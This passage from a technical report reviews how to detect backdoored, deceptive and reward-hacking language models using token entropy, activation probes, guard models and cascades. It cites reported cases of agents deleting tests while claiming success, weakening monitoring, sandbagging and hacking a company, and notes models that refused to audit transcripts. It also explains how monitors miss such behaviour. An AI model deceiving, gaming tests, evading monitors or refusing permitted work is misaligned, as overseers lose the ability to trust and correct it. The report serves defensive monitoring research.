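STRIP needs many runs per input, and prompts are harder to blend than images. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead look for excess certainty in a single reply from a language model. They expect the model to reproduce the attacker's text with near certainty because it trains on that text far more often than on any clean answer. For example, if 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the backdoor and training goes through the data three times, the model trains 3,000 times on the attacker's text and three times on each clean answer.

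ConfGuard raises an alarm after more than ten consecutive tokens for which the most likely candidate has a probability above 0.99. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a probability that high keeps the entropy below 0.18 nats, however the remaining probability is divided. An alarm for high entropy would therefore not go off during such a run.

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The five triggers included rare words, a particular sentence structure and the style of Shakespeare. In the main experiment, the attacker's text was always the same command, which downloads a script and runs it. The table gives recall and then the false positive rate, both averaged over the triggers.

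| Model | Questions about social situations | Commonsense questions | General chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 99.3% / 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 94.1% / 18.6% | 98.8% / 6.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 97.7% / 8.7% | 99.7% / 3.8% |

The check barely slowed replies (5.44 seconds each, against 5.42 without it). Its recall is very high, but on general chats it would raise about 38,000 to 60,000 false alarms per million conversations. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had a high false-alarm rate on commonsense questions because it had already trained on similar ones. A model could also produce a run of confident tokens when it recites harmless memorized text or copies a long list from the prompt.

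The experiment also counted a reply as a backdoor case only if it contained the attacker's whole text. It therefore tested detection of a memorized string, but a backdoor can instead teach a behavior whose wording changes each time.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested backdoors of that kind in published versions of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained these versions to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to analyze. For each response, Asad and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote, including its reasoning.

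In five of the six combinations, the false answers had lower average token probability than correct answers to clean prompts, and this measure separated the two with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 72B with the name trigger, the AUROC was 0.45, close to chance.

These models therefore differ from normal in the opposite direction to ConfGuard's models, probably because ConfGuard's models had one string to memorize, while these had to write an explanation for a false answer that changed with the question. The test format may also have contributed, since the original training used single-word answers and Asad and colleagues asked for a longer structured response. The wording of the triggers could have affected the probabilities too, because all the false answers in the comparison followed a trigger and none of the correct ones did.

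ConfGuard's memorized command has low entropy and most of the false answers have high entropy, so a monitor that flags only one extreme would miss one of the two. An operator could set alarms for both, but poems would then cause false alarms for high entropy and copied lists would cause them for low entropy.

The false answers are also a rare case where an uncertainty signal detected something that a behavioral classifier mostly missed. Asad and colleagues had GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, check each response for deception, and it flagged only 11 to 25% of the false answers in the six combinations. They had instructed it to flag only responses that showed evidence of an attempt to mislead, but the backdoored models' reasoning usually presented the false answer as correct. A fairer comparison would use a classifier that checks only whether the answer is true.

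### Token probabilities during deception

In the same paper, Asad and colleagues measured token probabilities on responses that their judge did label deceptive. They used two benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, whose prompts can lead models to deceive without instructing them to say anything false. In one scenario, the model plays a salesperson who has to convince customers that a counterfeit luxury product is authentic. Qwen3 32B recommended describing the product's luxurious look without naming a brand. When asked how likely this answer was to be factually correct, the model chose the lowest of ten categories, "almost certainly incorrect".

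The table compares two ways of detecting deceptive responses. One flags responses with low average token probability, and the other flags responses to which the model itself gives a low rating for truth.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC, low token probability | AUROC, low stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 32B, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
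| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |

Token probability did better only on GPT-OSS, where the judge labeled just 33 responses deceptive. The judge's labels seem fairly reliable, since they had an F1 score of 0.916 against human annotations for deceptive responses.

Token entropy also changed in different directions when the researchers told the models to give false answers to a set of ethical dilemmas. Compared with a neutral prompt, average entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.23 nats in GPT-OSS and by 0.04 to 0.08 in GLM, but fell by 0.06 to 0.14 in Qwen. As with jailbreaks, an operator would have to find out for each model whether high or low entropy was suspicious.

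Training a model to behave badly can lower its entropy overall. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on nearly 22,000 scenarios, each with an unethical choice as the target answer. Under the neutral prompt, average token entropy fell from 1.11 to 0.92 nats on the ethical dilemmas, from 1.22 to 1.08 on DeceptionBench and from 1.05 to 0.95 on MASK. Responses also became shorter. The researchers attribute this to a general change in how the model writes, because it appeared under every prompt they compared. An operator who compared entropy between versions of a model might notice such a change, but harmless fine-tuning can also reduce entropy.

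Stated belief did better because the question is about truth, which token probabilities measure only indirectly. It also worked when the researchers showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. On average, the models rated their deceptive answers at 0.16 to 0.56 and their other answers at 0.77 to 0.81.

But the question is useless if training has changed what the model reports as true. With the name trigger, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For Qwen, neither stated belief nor token probability separated false answers from correct ones.

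These experiments cover deception and false answers, but not reward hacking. They also use one response at a time, so they don't test semantic entropy, which might do better when a model deceives in only some of its responses to a scenario.

### Probes for deception

A behavior probe learns from examples of deception, so it doesn't depend on whether the model is uncertain. Anthropic published an early version in 2024 in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which uses "sleeper agents" to mean models with hidden triggers. In 2025 the safety lab Apollo Research trained linear probes on activations from models instructed to be honest or deceptive, and reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

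In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce Apollo's figure only by copying an apparent mistake in its published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe's score for a reply is an average over its tokens. When they set the threshold from the scores of whole replies, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Reaching a 1% false positive rate required a stricter threshold, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary replies used to set it.

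Recall of 73.2% at that rate is still good, but a prompt had told the models to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to know whether such probes also detect lies that a model has learned in training. This is hard to test because a model trained to say something false may just have learned to repeat it, so they count a statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise.

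They therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to show a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One version treats every user as female. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it uses the feminine forms of the verb and adjective. When a user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female but replies that it has no such information.

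The researchers tested the gender models on new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, to check that the belief wasn't confined to the training questions. The older Qwen model acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%.

The comparison includes Apollo's probe and a new one, Did-You-Lie. For Did-You-Lie, the model is asked whether it has just lied, and the probe uses the activations at its yes-or-no answer. A third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and classifies the reply from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that the detector classifies as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

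| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three methods did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell. Apollo's probe still scored lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was poorly placed to separate the two. The method based on output probabilities got worse by the most, even though it had been trained on labeled lies. This result doesn't show how well entropy would work, because the method uses the model's answers to later questions, not its uncertainty while lying.

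A language-model judge that could read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. However, the test favored the judge because Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. A model that lied without writing down its reasoning would be much harder for the judge to catch.

Probes can also have a high AUROC but low recall at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* trained probes to detect misleading reports by agents that use simulated email, shopping and payment services. The researchers ran the finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained the probes on its activations. A probe for deception had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a deceptive report, about one alarm in 530 would be correct at the 1% rate.

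This design works even when the agent's activations are unavailable, because a different model processes the transcript. The probe can therefore use only what the transcript contains, which makes it closer to a guard model than to a measurement of the agent's internal state.

Deception may be harder to detect from a model's activations while it writes a deceptive response than while a model judges the finished response. Asad and colleagues trained a probe on activations from models judging whether finished responses were deceptive, and it had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. When they applied the probe to activations recorded while the responses were being written, it did no better than random directions, after correcting for how well random directions can do by chance. The models may represent deception differently while writing, or averaging the activations over a whole response may have hidden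 the signal.

### Predicting unsafe answers from reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor time to act. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested if a monitor can use this reasoning to predict whether the answer to a harmful request will be safe. It used open models whose training on mathematics and science problems had weakened their earlier safety training.

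A model's written reasoning can be misleading. In one case, a model reasoned that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't help, but gave the instructions anyway. Chan and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning and compared it with monitors that used only the text. The table gives F1 scores for identifying safe answers from one model, s1.1, which has 7 billion parameters.

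| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Text classifier fine-tuned for the task | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Benchmark's own harm classifier | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

In a smaller test with 100 training examples and 60 test cases, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't. They later reported relying on features such as the length of the reasoning, which had no real connection to safety.

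The probe's lead was less consistent on other models. F1 also depends on each monitor's threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds, and on that measure the best text classifier scored 0.532 against the probe's 0.527 on one model and 0.611 against 0.542 on another. Some of the probe's advantage in F1 could therefore come from a better threshold.

The probe could use the activations after 20 sentences of reasoning to predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later. This suggests that much of the information about the outcome is present long before the answer, when an operator could still stop the model. An operator who can wait for the answer can give it to a guard model, which wouldn't have to infer the answer's safety from the reasoning.

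Every request in the experiment was harmful, so the results don't show how often the probe would interrupt ordinary conversations. The comparison also doesn't include an uncertainty score.

### Reward hacking

An agent that can't make its code pass a test may either report the failure or hack the reward by writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected result. If training has rewarded the hack often enough, the agent may choose it with little uncertainty.

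Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. The count includes behavior ranging from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests, so not every case is as serious as tampering with a test.

The researchers found a direction in the models' activations by subtracting the average activations for one set of simple code examples from the average for another. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that scored high along this direction. One such passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Passages like this suggest that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not just a quirk of the code examples.

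Goodfire reports that probes based on this signal generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that language-model judges miss when reading the agent's reasoning. The company sells monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The result also doesn't show that the probes are better overall, because the judges may catch cases that the probes miss. A fair comparison needs the recall of both at the same false positive rate.

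False alarms matter less, however, when the behavior is this common. If half of all runs contain reward hacking and a monitor has 50% recall and a 5% false positive rate, 91% of its alarms are correct. A developer could use such a monitor to find faulty training tasks, even if it would raise far too many false alarms on an assistant that rarely misbehaves.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked more closely at the moment when an agent chooses whether to hack. They used 103 long programming runs by Qwen3.5 27B, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. A second model labeled the sentences in which the agent's reasoning turned to hacking and those in which it explicitly declined to hack. These labels are imperfect, and the ones for hacking had an F1 score of 0.784 against human annotations.

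For each kind of sentence, the researchers computed how its average activations differed from those in the rest of the run. The two differences pointed partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Both kinds of sentence tend to come late in the reasoning, just before the agent acts, so Meek and colleagues suggest that the shared part represents the approaching end of the task. They removed this part by subtracting one difference from the other, which left a direction that separates hacking from declining.

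Like the shared part, a rise in token entropy before the agent acts might indicate only that a decision is near. The agent might be about to report a failure honestly.

Scores along the corrected direction fluctuated sharply before hacks, so the researchers suggest that a brief peak may predict a hack better than a high average. When they limited how far activations could go in this direction, the model hacked less without a comparable loss of ability. The direction therefore seems to influence whether the model hacks.

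Optimization against a monitor has made the monitor less effective. Chen and colleagues found this for first-token confidence, an uncertainty score. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found the same for behavior probes and text-based judges.

### Detecting unusual internal computation

All of these probes need examples of the bad behavior or something close to it, but mechanistic anomaly detection tries to work without them. Like the Mahalanobis detectors described earlier, it flags inputs whose activations are unusual compared with those from trusted examples. Researchers hope that a false answer caused by a trigger comes from a different internal process than an honest one, even when the model is equally confident in both.

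EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this idea on "quirky" models, which it had trained to give wrong answers in marked contexts. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked for every model and task. An operator with no examples of the bad behavior could not check in advance whether the chosen detector would work.

Such a detector may also be responding to the trigger rather than to the process that produces the false answer. For example, a model might answer falsely whenever a message contains a morning timestamp, when none of the trusted messages has a timestamp. The detector could then flag the triggered messages just because the timestamp is unfamiliar. Testing it on a model without the backdoor would help separate the two explanations, because the timestamp would be just as unfamiliar but the answers would be honest.

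The trusted examples must also be free of the behavior the operator wants to find. This is realistic for a rare trigger, but much less so for reward hacking at the rates Goodfire reports. If an operator used a random sample of those runs as trusted examples, most of them could contain hacks, and the detector might flag an agent for honestly reporting that it had failed.

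## Monitoring in deployed systems

Companies that run their own models can measure any of these signals on real traffic, but their published accounts mainly describe behavior probes and language models that review transcripts. The uncertainty these systems use is usually a monitor's uncertainty about its own verdict.

### OpenAI's layers

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviewed its internal coding agents after each session. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking examined the agents' tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

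By October the system had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The probes run on every token a model writes and escalate concerning activity so that people can intervene before an incident gets worse.

Putting the probes first makes sense because thorough investigation is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR investigated a swarm of OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face. METR spent roughly $400,000, or some $300 per transcript, on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, so a later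 layer can repeat the monitored agent's mistakes.

OpenAI evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are important because recorded incidents include only failures that somebody noticed.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the system's probe on synthetic conversations about these subjects, which a larger classifier had scored for harm. The probe learned to reproduce the scores from activations in all of the model's layers.

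Each score covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge every token as it appears. A harmful conversation may begin with harmless small talk, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat the small talk as suspicious. Anthropic therefore weights the training error at token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's smoothed score and τ is a constant, set to 1. A token with a score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the small talk as harmless at almost no cost. The same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

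In the final system, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that records what a system would do. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the false positive rate would be about 0.05%, far lower than in most of the experiments described so far.

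| System | Computation, relative to the previous system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The last system's low rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier system's rate, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts and would find one or none about half the time. The figures show that the probe greatly reduced the system's compute use, but not that it made the system harder to break.

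The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. The probe accounts for only part of that reduction, because a newer and better-optimized second-stage classifier had already cut computation to about a third. The final system also refused somewhat more traffic than the two-classifier system did.

The probe works well alongside the classifier because the two make different mistakes. On attack data, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. By contrast, the five guards in Feng's ensemble produced results too similar for combining them to help. Anthropic truncated the conversations in the probe analysis at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how the probe handles very long inputs.

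### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested inputs about 50 times as long. Their probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble legitimate questions about security. The training data therefore included attack requests labeled by security experts, ordinary user traffic, and harmless questions that look suspicious, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. They set each probe's threshold by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

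The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions that looked suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3% and 14.1% of the same sets. Both missed 8.6% of short attacks. When another model disguised the attacks inside stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

For the long tests, the researchers surrounded requests with software code to make prompts of up to about a million tokens. They trained the probes only on short prompts, except where noted.

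| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that adds up its highest token scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a million tokens almost completely dilutes the signal from a one-sentence harmful request. Taking the maximum score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a high-scoring token. The selected probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighboring tokens and then uses the highest of those averages. This gives a single odd token less influence, while a harmful sentence still stands out.

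Averages and maxima of token entropy have the same problem, so an entropy monitor for long agent sessions might also work better with short windows. It would still need to be compared with length alone, as Mallappa recommends.

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the better design, but it increased training costs 22-fold. This matters to a developer who has to retrain the probe for each new model.

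Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Flash. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and Flash's result when the score lies between two thresholds. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into production for Gemini, and this research informed their design.

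The system uses the probe's uncertainty about whether a request is malicious, not Gemini's uncertainty about its next word. Gemini might assign nearly all its probability to one word to begin its answer, even when the probe can't classify the request.

### Self-assessment

Anthropic has also started prompting Claude to assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each response. Claude then generates an assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little additional compute because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens.

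With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. A jailbreak that changes how Claude answers might also change how it assesses the answer. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found.

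The two January papers don't describe any monitoring signal based on output entropy. They mention cross-entropy, but only as the error that training minimizes. Self-assessment relies on written judgments rather than token probabilities. OpenAI's term "activation probes" doesn't tell us whether the probes measure uncertainty, because a developer can train a probe to predict uncertainty as easily as deception. Companies also have good reason to keep some details of their monitoring from attackers, so we can't conclude that nobody uses entropy.

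### How a cascade reduces false alarms

A cascade sends alarms from a monitor that uses little compute to one that uses more. In the earlier example, a million conversations contained 100 departures, and a monitor with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate raised 50 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a guard model checks all 10,049 alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 45 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which raises the share of true alarms from about 0.5% to about 31%.

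The general formula is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an alarm is real = π/(1 − π) × r₁/f₁ × r₂/f₂

Here π is the share of conversations with a departure, r₁ and f₁ are the first monitor's recall and false positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ are the guard's. In the example, the odds are 1/9,999 × 50 × 90, or 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%.

The guard's rates have to be measured on conversations that the first monitor flagged. A guard that flags 1% of ordinary conversations may flag many more of the ones that a probe flagged wrongly. If both respond to alarming words and the guard also flags 10% of the probe's false alarms, 45 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so only 4% are real.

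A cascade also can't recover what its first stage misses. The guard never receives the other 50 departures, so the whole system's recall is 45%. The operator could also send the guard a random 5% of the unflagged conversations, but that would make almost six times as much work for the guard. The sample would contain 2.5 of the missed departures on average, and none about 8% of the time. It would mainly be useful for estimating how much the first stage misses.

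### Departures in real coding sessions

Some departures are far more common than one in 10,000. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language-model judge to assess about 8,600 real coding sessions from two collections. In the public collection, agents severely misrepresented their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests. In sessions from Transluce, the research group that ran the study, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

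This difference strongly affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of such cases at a 5% false positive rate. About 23% of its alarms would be correct if the behavior occurred in 1.8% of sessions, but only 1.6% if it occurred in 0.1%.

Those rates are realistic for current models. Hall and Thompson asked several, including GPT-6 Astra, to find misbehavior in human-labeled agent transcripts. At a 5% false positive rate, the best model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (an agent deliberately hiding its abilities). Hall and Thompson conclude that model reviewers cannot feasibly catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is.

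The estimate works because the operator can correct for known error rates. If q is the share of sessions that the reviewer flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, then

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

With the rates above, if a reviewer flags 6.35% of sessions, an estimated 1.8% contain the behavior. When the behavior is rare, this estimate is sensitive to error in the false positive rate. If the true false positive rate were 6%, the estimate would be only about 0.5%.

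### Where uncertainty signals could help

Operators cannot fully investigate every conversation, so an uncertainty signal could help them choose which ones to check. In the cascade example, suppose the most uncertain 5% of unflagged conversations contain 15% of the missed departures. Sending these to the guard would uncover 7 or 8 departures, compared with 2 or 3 from a random sample of the same size.

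The operator would have to verify that assumption on its own traffic. Random sampling also isn't the only alternative, since the guard could use the same compute to check the conversations that came closest to triggering the behavior probe. On simulated traffic, the entropy detector CPD Online reduced guard model runs by up to 42%, but it wasn't compared with a behavior probe in the same role.

Reserving some of the guard's time for uncertain conversations would probably be safer than adding the uncertainty score to the probe's score. When Feng and colleagues added perplexity to their guard's score, recall on hidden tool calls fell. If the time were reserved separately, uncertain conversations couldn't displace the probe's strongest alarms. The operator would also need to keep a small random sample, because they can't tell from the most uncertain conversations alone how much the system misses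 elsewhere.

Uncertainty could also help find problems for which nobody has labeled examples. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a similar search based on user sentiment. Language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's sentiment worsened, assess whether ChatGPT might have caused it, and group the results by theme. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behavior.

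A signal that doubles the odds of a violation would make a poor alarm. If one in 1,000 conversations without worsening sentiment broke the rules, only about one in 500 with it would. But the signal could still help reviewers discover new kinds of failure, because they need only a few examples of each kind before the developer can train a behavior probe to find the rest. High entropy could also guide this search if it raises the odds by a similar amount.

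Behavioral classifiers are an alternative to uncertainty signals even for harms that have no labeled examples. A language model can apply a general description of harm to such cases, and self-assessment has already found misuse that other methods overlooked.

### Asking a person before acting

If an agent can spend money or delete files, its operator may prefer that it ask before acting rather than set off an alarm afterward. Robotics researchers have developed this idea in some detail.

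*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the table. The language model lists possible actions, each with a letter, and gives each letter a probability. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person for help.

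With a threshold of 0.3, the system would ask a question if its probabilities were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.40 for the metal one, but not if it gave either bowl a probability of 0.95. The same rule would make the agent in the earlier refund example ask which Maria Lopez the customer meant, because its probabilities for the two accounts were 0.55 and 0.45.

KnowNo sets the threshold using examples with known answers, so that the remaining actions include a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 85%. In the other 15% of cases, the robot may act confidently and wrongly. An assistant that is confident it should report a playlist as created would also not stop to ask.

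Other methods monitor the robot while it moves. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when the robot's observations and actions become too unfamiliar. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the internal activations of general-purpose robot models from both successful and failed runs, and tests it on new tasks. In this report's terms, FAIL-Detect is an out-of-distribution detector and SAFE is closer to a behavior probe.

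Both use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that lets the operator choose the false alarm rate. In a simple version, the operator records the highest score in each of n successful runs, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, as long as it comes from the same conditions as the others. Because each score covers a whole run, the rate doesn't grow with the number of checks.

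The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of runs the operator might have collected, so it is weaker than the 95% confidence that Gao asks for. Very low false alarm rates also require more data. A rate of 0.05%, similar to the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refused, would require at least 1,999 successful runs.

Robots are also an easier case because they fail often, so a larger share of a detector's alarms are correct. People who write jailbreaks may also try to avoid detection, which isn't a concern when a robot drops a cup.

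### Upkeep and access

Conformal prediction no longer guarantees the false alarm rate when conditions change, and every update to a language model changes them. Suppose average entropy in acceptable conversations follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.00 nats and a standard deviation of 0.10, so a threshold of 1.23 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 1.10, the same threshold flags about 9% of acceptable conversations.

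A drop in entropy would be harder to notice. If the update lowers the normal mean by 0.10 nats, to 0.90, false alarms almost disappear. But if the mean for departures also falls by 0.10, from 1.20 to 1.10, recall drops from 37% to 9%. An operator who tracked only the number of alarms might think the new model was better behaved. A shift of this size is plausible, since alignment training lowered Zephyr's average token entropy by 0.40 nats in Liu's experiment.

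Behavior probes have a similar problem, because a new model may represent the same information with different activations. The operator has to collect new activations and probably retrain the probe. The operator can keep a guard model that receives only text, but still has to check its threshold because the new model writes differently.

Language-model reviewers also change. When Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, both refused to label the transcripts, although a different prompt might have worked. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. An operator should therefore keep a fixed set of labeled conversations and rerun the whole cascade on comparable conversations after each update. To test signals from inside the model, the operator needs fresh replies from the new model, because the old replies reflect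 the old model's choices.

Operators also need to decide in advance what to save. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full probabilities for a million-token session would take up about 256 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The entropy alone would take up only two megabytes. Operators that save neither can recompute the probabilities by running the transcript through the same version of the model with the same instructions, as long as that version remains available. An outside investigator who receives only transcripts of a closed model has to rely on the text.
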